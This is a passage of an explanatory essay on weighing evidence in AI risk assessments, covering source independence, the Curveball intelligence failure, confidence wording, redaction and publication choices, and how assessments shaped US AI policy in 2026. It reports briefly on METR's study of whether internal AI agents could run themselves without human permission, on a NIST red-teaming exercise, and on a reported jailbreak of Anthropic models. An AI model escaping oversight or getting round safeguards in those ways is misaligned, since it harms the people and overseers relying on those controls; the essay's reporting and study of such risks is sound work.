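The assessor may not be able to tell which of these situations applies. If the assessor has read all the notes and still sees an even chance that the five accounts have a single origin, the probability is halfway between 43% and 98%, or about 71%.

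Assessors can easily overlook insiders who had no complaint. With the same figures, an insider would call security adequate 40% of the time if the claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false, so each reassuring report halves the odds that the claim is true. Five complaints and five reassurances, all independent, would put the probability of the claim at about 65%. An assessor who counted only the complaints would report 98%. The 65% figure assumes that worried staff were no more willing to talk than anyone else.

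Nobody knows the true inputs, so the assessor should try several values. If each report were only twice as likely when the claim is true, five independent reports would put the claim's probability at 89%. With a starting figure of 5% and the original ratio, they would put it at 93%. Both results are high, so neither guess matters very much here. It matters far more whether the reports are independent, which the assessor can investigate.

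### How to find a shared origin

The simplest method is to trace each account back, person by person, to someone who saw the event or a document that recorded it. The assessor then counts these original sources instead of the people interviewed, and should try to see any document that several accounts lead back to.

Witnesses don't always remember where they heard something, so the assessor should also look for signs that their accounts share a source. Five people who independently noticed weak security would probably mention different weaknesses, have learned of them at different times and disagree about some details. If all five say that "about 40 people" can copy the model, and the real number is 65, they probably got the figure from the same place. An odd phrase that appears in several interviews also suggests a shared source.

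News stories can make one account look like two. An insider may tell a journalist about a problem, and a second insider may read the article and mention the problem to an assessor. The assessor should ask whether each witness knew about the problem before the article came out.

Several independent witnesses may describe the same event. If five people each report seeing the same engineer take home a laptop with a model on it, the assessor can be nearly certain that it happened, but it is still only one lapse. If such a lapse triples the odds that security is inadequate, the assessor should triple them once, not five times.

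### Curveball

American intelligence agencies made several of these mistakes before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they relied on Curveball, a defector who invented stories about mobile biological weapons factories. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to find out what had gone wrong, describes the case in detail in its 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq.

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on what he said, but would not let American officials question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Department's human intelligence service sent out almost 100 reports from him. It did not try to check his honesty, because it regarded itself as a "conduit" and thought checking was the analysts' job. The analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but they could not investigate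 him.

They did receive warnings. An American official met Curveball once, in May 2000, for a medical test. The official thought Curveball had a hangover and noticed that he spoke excellent English, though the foreign service had said he spoke none. By early 2001, that service was describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002, a second foreign service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of people who make things up.

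Physical evidence also counted against Curveball. Images of one site showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile factories used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. This reasoning made his claim almost impossible to disprove, since analysts explained away a blocked path and would have taken a clear one as support. An assessor who suspects an AI company of hiding incidents could make the same mistake by treating clean logs as proof of a cover-up.

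The evidence supporting Curveball's account was weaker than it looked. In December 2002, a CIA manager argued that it showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. An honest witness and a liar who had both visited a building would each describe it correctly, so a correct description should barely have raised anyone's estimate of the odds that he was telling the truth.

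In October 2002, the agencies told policymakers with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports, while three other people had supplied one each. The agencies had known since May that one of the three was a fabricator, but the Defense Department's intelligence service had never recalled his report, so analysts began using it again. Another of the three withdrew his account a year later.

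The estimate also called Curveball "credible". According to the WMD Commission, the agencies apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought he was trustworthy. The estimate did not mention that the agencies had never had direct access to him.

### How the doubts disappeared

That autumn, a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and added that his service would deny this officially. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

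On 19 December, an assistant to the CIA's deputy director called a meeting to settle how far to trust Curveball. The manager who doubted him argued with a weapons analyst who believed him, and the assistant sided with the analyst. In a summary the next day, the assistant wrote that the agencies had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review", and put the doubts further down in milder language.

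On 27 January 2003, a CIA office abroad warned headquarters about Curveball, saying that "the source himself is problematical". Nine days later, Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in a speech to the United Nations. Powell had spent days trying to remove weak evidence from the speech, but the commission found no sign that anyone had told him about the doubts.

The division chief says he warned the deputy director and the director of the CIA before the speech. The deputy director does not remember this, and the director denies it. The commission could not settle who was right, but concluded that the criticism "grew less pointed when expressed in writing" and as it moved up the chain of command.

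Some officials knew that Curveball was unreliable but not that the case depended on him, while others knew how important he was but say they never heard about the doubts. A few knew both and did not tell policymakers. An AI assessment team can guard against this by listing its most important sources in one place, with the doubts about each next to the findings that could not be supported without it. Anyone who raised a doubt should see how the final draft describes it.

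Curveball's claims also affected conclusions about subjects he had not discussed. One analyst told the commission that specialists in chemical weapons had been coming to think Iraq had few of them, but changed their minds because a country that was hiding biological weapons would probably hide chemical ones too. The commission calls this layering, which means building one judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. The effect can be large. If a conclusion needs three things to be true, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 51% likely.

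Curveball claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a weapons site in 1998, but records later showed that he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May. An analyst had argued in late 2003 that Curveball was a fabricator. A superior accused the analyst of "making waves", and the analyst later had to leave the CIA's weapons analysis centre.

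The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements. It also thought that suspicion of Iraq was reasonable, since Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before. But analysts became so suspicious that they were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons. Most insiders at AI companies are surely more honest than Curveball, who wanted asylum, but a team that checks sources this badly would also miss honest mistakes.

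### Likelihood and confidence

After Iraq, Congress required the agencies to properly explain the uncertainty in their judgements. Directive 203 now gives them two sets of terms for likelihood and recommends that analysts not mix the two.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
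| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

These terms are much clearer than an unexplained "very low", but they are still crude. In the security example, an assessor could have called the claim "unlikely" both before and after one report, even though that report raised the probability from 20% to 43%. The terms also don't distinguish between very small risks. A 1% chance of a catastrophe is much worse than a 0.001% chance, so an assessor should give numbers for possible catastrophes.

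Likelihood is how probable an event is. Confidence is how well founded that estimate is, which depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence and how well the analysts understand the subject. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can have high confidence in that figure. An assessor who hears two contradictory interviews might also give a 50% chance that a company's security is inadequate, but should have low confidence in that figure because one good document could move it to 10% or 90%.

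ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader can't easily tell from "We have moderate confidence that a theft is likely" whether the writer is hedging about the theft or about the evidence. Two sentences are clearer: "A theft is likely. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because two security engineers described the same weakness but we have not seen the logs."

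Probability and confidence are not completely separate measures. A judgement that something is 98% likely leaves almost no room for error, so it makes little sense to hold it with low confidence. An assessor who fears that five reports have a single origin should lower the 98%, because keeping the number and adding "low confidence" would mislead the reader.

The directive doesn't define high, moderate and low confidence, and agencies have used different criteria, so an AI assessment should explain its own. For example, it could define low confidence as meaning that a single piece of evidence the team could realistically obtain might move the probability by more than 30 percentage points.

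### When the sources disagree

In another invented case, a company describes its biological-weapons filter as effective in its risk report, but five staff members tell an assessor that it doesn't work. A government institute tests the model and gets two partly useful answers in 40 attempts, which could mean that the filter has a gap or only that it sometimes misses things.

The assessor should first check whether the sources are describing the same thing. The company may mean that the filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests when it is on, while the staff may mean that nobody switched it on for one group of users. They could both be right, as in the case of Anthropic's contractor platforms. If the institute tested only the public website, its result has little bearing on the staff's complaint.

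A vague dispute about whether "safeguards work" then becomes a checkable claim that, between January and June, the filter was off on at least one platform where people could use the model.

Next, the assessor traces the five staff accounts back to two sources. One engineer saw the filter's settings. A manager on another team typed in a test question that the filter should have blocked, and got an answer. The other three heard the story from the engineer.

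The calculation might go like this:

- The claim starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.
- Two independent staff accounts, each three times as likely if the claim is true, raise the odds to 9 to 4.
- A company might well praise its filter without knowing about a gap. If 60% of companies with a gap would do so, compared with 90% of companies without one, the company's report multiplies the odds by two-thirds, to 6 to 4.
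- The government test would probably have had the same result either way, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

The probability is now 60%. That figure is only a rough estimate, but it helps the assessor decide what to request next. Another independent staff account would raise the probability to about 82%. A complete record of the filter's settings could change it much more. If a clean record were 20 times as likely without a gap as with one, it would cut the probability to about 7%, while a record showing the filter switched off would make a gap almost certain. The assessor should request that record first, and for every platform, so that the request doesn't point to the engineer. The institute could then repeat its test on the platform where the manager got an answer.

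The company may refuse because it is hiding a gap, but it could also be protecting trade secrets or following a lawyer's advice. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors even after he had destroyed his stockpiles, partly to look strong. The assessment should record the refusal and treat it as, at most, weak evidence of a gap.

If nothing more arrives, GAO gives auditors several options. They can narrow the question so that they no longer need the weak evidence, explain its limits next to the finding, or report the limits as a finding in their own right. The assessor could write:

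> It is likely (about 60%) that the company's biological-weapons filter was off on at least one platform between January and June. We have low confidence in this judgement, which depends mainly on two staff accounts with separate origins that we could not check against records. The company describes the filter as effective but did not give us the settings records we requested. A government test did not help settle the question. If complete records showed that the filter was on for every platform, we would judge a gap very unlikely.

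The assessor could be much more confident in a second finding: "The company has not shown us that its filter covered every platform." The assessor knows this directly, and it is true whoever is right about the gap.

The common phrase "the evidence is mixed" would be worse than either finding, because the minister couldn't tell which conclusion the evidence better supports. Another common phrase, "we found no evidence that safeguards failed", would also be worse. It would be false, because two people gave first-hand accounts of a failure.

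A law may require the company to prove that its safeguards work. That requirement can decide the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive, but it shouldn't change the 60% estimate. The American government held that Iraq had to prove it had no banned weapons, but the WMD Commission thought intelligence analysts should have used a more neutral standard. An assessor should estimate what is probably true and leave the minister to apply the legal test.

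### A checklist for someone else's assessment

An official who receives a finished assessment usually can't repeat the work, but can put these questions to the people who wrote it:

1. What exactly is the claim, and what period does it cover?
2. How many separate origins does the evidence for each main finding have?
3. Who on the team questioned the most important source or saw the original record?
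4. Which statements are observations, and which are the team's assumptions or judgements?
5. What percentages do the likelihood words stand for, and what are the reasons for the level of confidence?
6. What evidence pointed the other way, and why did it not change the conclusion?
7. Which findings would collapse if the most important source were wrong?
8. Did anyone on the team disagree, and does that person accept how the final text describes the disagreement?
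9. What new evidence would change the team's mind, and has anyone asked for it?

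## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

After reaching a conclusion, assessors must decide how much of the evidence to publish. Readers can check only the evidence they see, but publishing all of it could expose a source, reveal a company's trade secrets to its rivals or help someone build a weapon.

Having more readers makes it much more likely that someone will spot a mistake. Suppose each expert who reads an assessment has a 5% chance of noticing a particular mistake. If only four people have the clearance to read it, the chance that at least one of them notices is about 19%. With 100 readers, the chance is over 99%. Experts with similar training tend to miss the same things, so the second figure is too optimistic, but 100 readers are still far more likely to catch the mistake than four.

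Some reasons for secrecy last longer than others. A source may need protection for decades, while a training method may be common knowledge in two years, and a security flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has fixed it. Embarrassment is a bad reason to withhold anything, but companies and officials can easily describe an embarrassing fact as commercially sensitive. Assessors should therefore record why they withheld each item and set a date to reconsider it.

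### The options

| Option | What readers can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | All the evidence | Nobody can take back a dangerous detail |
| Redaction, with a statement about the cuts | The evidence that remains | Readers have to trust the assessor about whether the cuts matter |
| A classified annex | The public part | The public part may sound more certain than the annex |
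| An independent reader of the full version | That reader's published opinion | The reader may depend on the company or agency for access |
| No publication | Nothing | Outsiders may not even know that the assessment exists |

Assessors can combine these options. METR (2026), for example, read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report and commented on what the company had removed from the public version.

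A classified annex works only if the public part has the same conclusions and the same doubts. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies published a short version of their secret estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the agencies had dropped many of the secret version's caveats, so the public read a more confident judgement than they had made. Someone should compare a report's public and classified versions sentence by sentence before publication.

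A statement about redactions should give readers some idea of what is missing. An invented example might read:

> We removed 14 passages at the company's request. Nine described training methods and five described security, including three that made it look worse. Our conclusion does not depend on any of the 14, but those three would probably make readers more worried.

The assessor can keep the company's secrets and still tell readers whether the cuts make the risk look higher or lower. The assessor can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full document, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. If the document is released ten years later, readers can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed it.

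### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR described its publication procedure in detail in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. With the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could have set themselves running without human knowledge or permission between 16 February and 16 March. METR concluded that they plausibly could have done so on a small scale, but could not have made the operation very hard to stop.

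The procedure had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public information about it METR could disclose. It could ask METR to remove a detail or make it anonymous.
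4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. This was a notice, not a request for approval, although METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments.
5. METR stated whether the redactions mattered.

According to that statement, the companies' cuts had removed nothing "important to our conclusions", apart from exceptions marked in the report. This is much more useful than blacked-out text alone, because readers learn that the hidden evidence would not have reversed the result.

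But METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls this judgement subjective. Companies also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not flag those cuts individually. The public evidence for these claims is therefore somewhat weaker than the evidence METR had.

METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, without waiting for a company to release a model. Its *Progress Report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessments of one model at launch. A fixed schedule would also make secrecy easier to notice, because if an assessment were due every six months, people would ask why one had not appeared.

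### What company approval does to independence

The four companies could remove evidence about themselves, such as an example of an agent misbehaving, but they had no right to approve METR's public report and could not make METR write that their agents were harmless. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval, and METR calls the new arrangement a meaningful improvement.

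Each company could also leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, until it approved the use of its non-public information. This power may matter more, because readers know that four companies finished but not whether any others dropped out.

Suppose ten companies join an assessment and three have serious problems, but two of those three leave quietly. The published report covers the remaining eight, one of which has serious problems. Even if every sentence in the report is true, the rate appears to be 12.5% when it was really 30%.

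METR says its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. Partly for this reason, it offered the silent exit and objected to a redaction only when it had a fairly strong case. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. That may have encouraged them to share more, but it makes the report less useful to an official choosing which company to inspect first.

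METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful editor would cut such claims, but only someone with the private reports could check whether METR cut flattering ones just as readily.

METR says companies have also given it free access to their models, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. A company that disliked a report could presumably end that access. Nobody has shown that METR changed a conclusion to keep its access, and METR stands by its conclusions. It also admits that it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account.

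Assessors have to keep secrets after publication too. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality and animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", for models that companies have not announced. Staff practise answering awkward questions. The policy warns them against confirming that METR *doesn't* have access to something, because if they deny having access to three models and decline to comment on a fourth, a listener can guess that they are testing the fourth.

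Under the policy, staff also should not comment on a company on the basis of non-public information. This rule protects the companies' trust, but if a company's spokesperson makes a misleading claim, the outsiders who know it is misleading may have to keep quiet. An assessor could agree in advance that it may publicly correct any false statement about its own findings.

A government with legal powers doesn't have to let companies withdraw without public disclosure. Even without such powers, it can announce which companies it has invited before the work begins, so that everyone can see which ones drop out. Fewer companies might then agree to take part, and officials would have to decide whether the openness was worth that. METR's choice to let companies withdraw privately was probably reasonable for a first attempt, since a stricter procedure might have produced no report.

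### A report that NIST did not publish

Governments also withhold their own work. In October 2024, a few dozen AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make AI systems misbehave. NIST organised the exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The systems included Meta's Llama model and a tool for making AI avatars. *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (Will Knight, WIRED, 2025) reports that the teams found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, including by producing misinformation or leaking personal data.

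The researchers also tested NIST's own guidance on AI risks and found some of its categories too poorly defined to be useful in practice. Companies were already using that guidance, so this may have been the most valuable result. The figure of 139 is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would run into any of the problems.

Participants helped write a report on the results near the end of the Biden administration, but NIST never published it. One of them confirms this in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), notes that it was January 2025, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. President Trump took office that month. The participant knew the work first-hand but only hints at why NIST didn't publish the report, and may also have been one of WIRED's sources.

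WIRED's anonymous sources gave several explanations. People familiar with the matter said this was one of several NIST documents on AI held back for fear of a clash with the incoming administration. One participant blamed a move away from subjects associated with diversity programmes. Others suspected that officials had become more interested in weapons risks, or wanted better relations with technology companies. A source who had worked at NIST said publishing had become very difficult even under President Biden.

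These explanations could all be partly true, but no public document or named official confirms any of them, and neither NIST nor the Commerce Department responded to WIRED. NIST did not publish the report, and several people with knowledge of the exercise suspect political reasons. But it would go too far to say that the Trump administration suppressed the report, since the decision may have come before the inauguration.

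Danger to the public is not a convincing reason to withhold the whole document, because NIST could have described each kind of weakness in general terms and sent the exact prompts only to the companies concerned. The White House evidently saw some value in such exercises, since its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a similar one.

An agency can prevent much of this suspicion by announcing, before a test begins, when it will publish the results and who can block publication. If someone does block it, the agency can publish a one-page notice giving the reason. In July, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported that technology companies and policy groups were worried about how little the government was telling them, and that its civilian and intelligence agencies did not seem to be coordinating.

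### Two disclosures about encryption

Two events in late 2026 show the difference publication can make. In both, AI systems found weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank logins and private messages secret.

On 30 November, Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography, a family of methods that should resist attack by future quantum computers. The US government has built several of its new encryption standards on these methods. A computer program had checked each step of the proofs, so readers did not have to trust Anthropic or its AI to get the logic right.

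A checked proof doesn't show whether a result matters in practice, so people still had to work that out. Anthropic had given the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, and their group published its view on the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new quantum attack becomes relatively more effective as a number called *n*, the size of each block in the system, increases. For a fixed number of blocks, its running time grows roughly like this:

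running time ≈ *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*

That is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected, which counts against the theory. But the two main American standards keep *n* at 256 and add more blocks for more security. Even against the smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits. CIRG therefore recommended continuing the move to the new standards, but warned that someone would probably improve the attack.

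Others could check this reasoning. A day later, Ryan (2026) published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* for the security company Trail of Bits, and also concluded that the attack did not break lattice cryptography. On 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It gave no detailed reasons, but a sceptic could check the proofs.

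The second disclosure came on 2 December. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), three government offices announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but the offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency, America's code-breaking agency, urged the owners of classified and military systems to change their encryption faster. The agency did not say which systems the discoveries affected or what the companies had found, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

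There was a good reason to withhold the method. Replacing encryption takes years, and an executive order in June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish. Publishing a working attack before then could have helped criminals and spies read other people's data. But officials could probably have explained more without revealing the method.

For example, Matishak and Martin could not tell on 2 December whether the warning was about Anthropic's lattice papers. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) clarified on 5 December that the unpublished weaknesses were unrelated to those papers and did not affect the new standards. The lattice papers raised long-term doubts about the new encryption, while the secret findings were about the old kind. A bank that confused the two might have delayed its upgrade, which was the opposite of what officials wanted. Explaining the difference on the first day seems unlikely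 to have helped an attacker.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of the guesses people made meanwhile. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the two main types of encryption on today's web were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one widely used type was "broken", in the cryptographer's sense. A former NSA official said people were reading too much into the warnings.

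The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda studied the NSA's guidance and inferred from the algorithms the agency told people to remove that the discovery might be a way to break a common type of encryption without a quantum computer. His inference may be wrong, but a foreign intelligence agency could have read the same guidance. Withholding the names may therefore have hidden less from skilled adversaries than from ordinary companies trying to decide what to replace first.

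In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin, which relies on encryption, fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Soghoian worries that panic will lead organisations to rush upgrades and break important systems.

The public had some evidence that the warning was sincere. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses separately, though they didn't say whether these were the same ones. Both also moved up their plans to replace their own encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Companies don't usually take on that much work for a danger they consider imaginary. But outsiders can't tell from the new schedule which systems are weak or how long they have.

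An independent reader could have helped here, as CIRG did with the lattice papers. Soghoian understands that people who know the secret findings have had to promise secrecy, but argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. Without revealing the method, a few respected experts could say whether they agreed with the government about how urgent the problem was, and which systems to replace first.

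It would also help if someone other than the NSA chose what to release. The NSA protects American secrets, but it also reads foreign ones, so it can benefit when a weakness stays unknown. Soghoian would prefer NIST to speak for the government. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question nobody can answer without access to classified information.

The NSA may soon have more control over such findings. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed sources who say the agency is considering security clearances for sensitive AI research on encryption and a right to see important results first. They also say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such research at the NSA's request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them. If they became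 rules, a group like CIRG might need the government's permission both to see the next set of results and to tell the public what it thought of them.

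## How assessments reach policy decisions

Many assessments lead to no decision. Whether one does depends partly on its quality, but also on how it reaches the people who can act and what else those people want.

### The routes

Assessments are hardest for officials to ignore when the law requires a reply. When GAO makes a recommendation to a US federal agency, the agency's head has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done or plans to do about it. Revolving Door Project's *The U.S. Government Isn’t Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a March 2026 GAO report on AI and privacy. GAO found that the White House budget office's guidance to agencies did not adequately address eight of ten privacy problems, and recommended that the office fix it. The budget office had to reply by about September, but it could comply by replying that it disagreed.

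A private briefing is much faster. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called a meeting with the heads of large banks to warn them about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) cites two unnamed people on the meeting, which Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, then confirmed on television. Most briefings are not confirmed this way, so outsiders rarely know what an official heard or from whom.

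A legislative hearing puts evidence on the public record and lets lawmakers question witnesses, though a committee can't usually order an agency to act. Public pressure, such as the July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 AI company employees, can force a subject onto the agenda without settling the details. In May 2026, the activist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

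The last route is a trigger written into a rule, such as the threshold of 10^26 computing operations that brings a developer under the main parts of California's SB 53. A trigger takes effect without anyone having to persuade a minister, but only if someone can measure whether a model has met it.

### How to test a claim of influence

Organisations that write reports like to say that they changed policy, and sometimes they did. Four checks help to tell.

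- **Dates.** The report has to come before the decision, and before officials drafted it.
- **Matching text.** An unusual phrase or number in both documents is good evidence. A common idea in both is weak evidence.
- **Officials' own statements.** What officials wrote at the time is worth more than what they say later, when they may prefer to credit a scientist than a lobbyist.
- **Rival explanations.** The decision might have happened anyway because of an accident, an election or another report.

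Suppose a think tank recommends a duty to report AI incidents, and a government creates one six months later. If 20 other groups had recommended the same thing, the think tank can't claim much credit. But if it had proposed an odd reporting deadline of 73 hours, and the law has the same deadline, somebody in government almost certainly read its report.

### The Gladstone report, nearly three years on

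Gladstone AI's March 2024 report to the State Department drew on confidential interviews with company insiders. The table compares three of its main proposals with the closest step the US government had taken on each by December 2026.

| Proposal | Nearest federal action | How close |
|---|---|---|
| An observatory to track advanced AI for the government | CAISSI's model tests; a Pentagon steering committee | Partial |
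| An agency to license advanced models | None | No match |
| Legal limits on the computing power used in training | A reporting threshold from October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | Weaker, and earlier than the report |

The Pentagon committee is the best candidate for influence. Congress created it in the annual defence law. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* shows that the law required the defence secretary to set it up by 1 April 2026. The dates fit, but there is little other evidence of influence. The committee's members are mostly senior Pentagon officials and officers, such as the vice chiefs of the armed services, and a military that plans to use advanced AI has its own reasons to study it. The dates do not fit for CAISSI, because the Commerce Department announced its predecessor in November 2023.

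The computing threshold in President Biden's order also can't be traced to Gladstone's report, which came out more than four months later. The Harris brothers had been briefing officials since 2021, so they could have influenced the order privately, but nobody has produced evidence that they did. In any case, the order required companies to report large training runs, whereas Gladstone wanted Congress to ban runs above a limit. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists the order as defunct.

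Licensing came closest to adoption in May 2026, when Hassett spoke of releasing models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The idea was dropped before the end of the month. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, about a month before Hassett's remarks, explains the proposal much better than Gladstone's report, which had come out more than two years earlier.

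The public evidence that Gladstone changed federal policy is therefore weak. Its report may still have made some officials quicker to take Mythos seriously, but only those officials could confirm it. A department that wants to know whether its commissioned reports are worth the money could list the assessments its officials used for each decision.

### What came before the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on vetting advanced models. The case that evidence influenced this one is much stronger.

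CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces the order to Mythos, which Anthropic said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Banks were already worried. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that they warned Bessent that advanced models could endanger critical systems, including those they use to send each other money through the Federal Reserve. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first three months of 2026. Private alternatives could not handle all the payments if Fedwire stopped.

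The text of the order fits this history. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to measure models' cyber capabilities and puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Its vetting provisions don't cover biological weapons or loss of control, which an order prompted by general alarm about AI would probably have included. The Treasury was also an unusual choice to lead on software flaws, most likely made because of Bessent's involvement.

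Much of this evidence came from interested parties. Anthropic benefits if people think its model is powerful, and banks would like the government to help defend them. But AISI's own test of Mythos Preview in April supported the warnings about its hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos's abilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), so the danger was not limited to one company's product.

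### How the order shrank

| | Plan in early May | Draft of 21 May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | All new models | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability | The same |
| What is the government's role? | A formal part in vetting models before release | Reviewing models that developers volunteer | The same |
| How long is its early access? | Not settled | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |

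Most of the narrowing happened before the public dispute. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the May draft already explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. The White House invited the heads of five companies to watch Trump sign it on 21 May, then cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some were already in the air.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's adviser David Sacks had all spoken to the president since the previous evening. Semafor reports that OpenAI supported the order, so the industry was not united. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a turf dispute among officials, in which Bessent complained that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly.

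There are several explanations for the cancellation. Trump said the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. An unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", and someone in the industry questioned why the Treasury should have a leading role. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks reportedly raised the concern that a voluntary review would become compulsory.

Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, finds the signed order nearly identical to the shelved one, except that the waiting period was cut from 90 days to 30. The Treasury kept its role. The cut addresses the complaint about delay, so that complaint probably mattered more than the other objections, at least to whoever rewrote the order. However, the waiting period was also the easiest thing to change.

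### What stayed voluntary

The order sets deadlines for federal agencies but makes participation optional for AI companies. A developer may ask whether its model is powerful enough to qualify, give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model next. Early access is capped at 30 days with no minimum, so a company that gave officials two days would comply. The period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before its public release.

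CSIS doubts that any of this will change what companies do, because most of the large ones had already agreed to let CAISSI test their models. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Lennett also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who instead fears that officials will use a nominally voluntary scheme to control much more than security.

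Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Agencies finished the detailed framework by the August deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not say what was in it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold, which is classified. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting accepted the arrangement, and that the administration did not plan to publish it. A scientist who thinks a new model is dangerous therefore can't check whether it crosses the threshold, or argue that the threshold is in the wrong place.

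### Ten days later

The government soon showed that it could act without the companies' consent. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The public evidence for the Anthropic export controls order was thin. Anthropic said officials had given it "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning a way around the safeguards that works only in some cases (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The head of a cybersecurity company who had seen the research told Fortune (2026) that its purpose was not offensive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order. DW reports that the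 government lifted the controls about three weeks later and that Anthropic agreed to cooperate with it.

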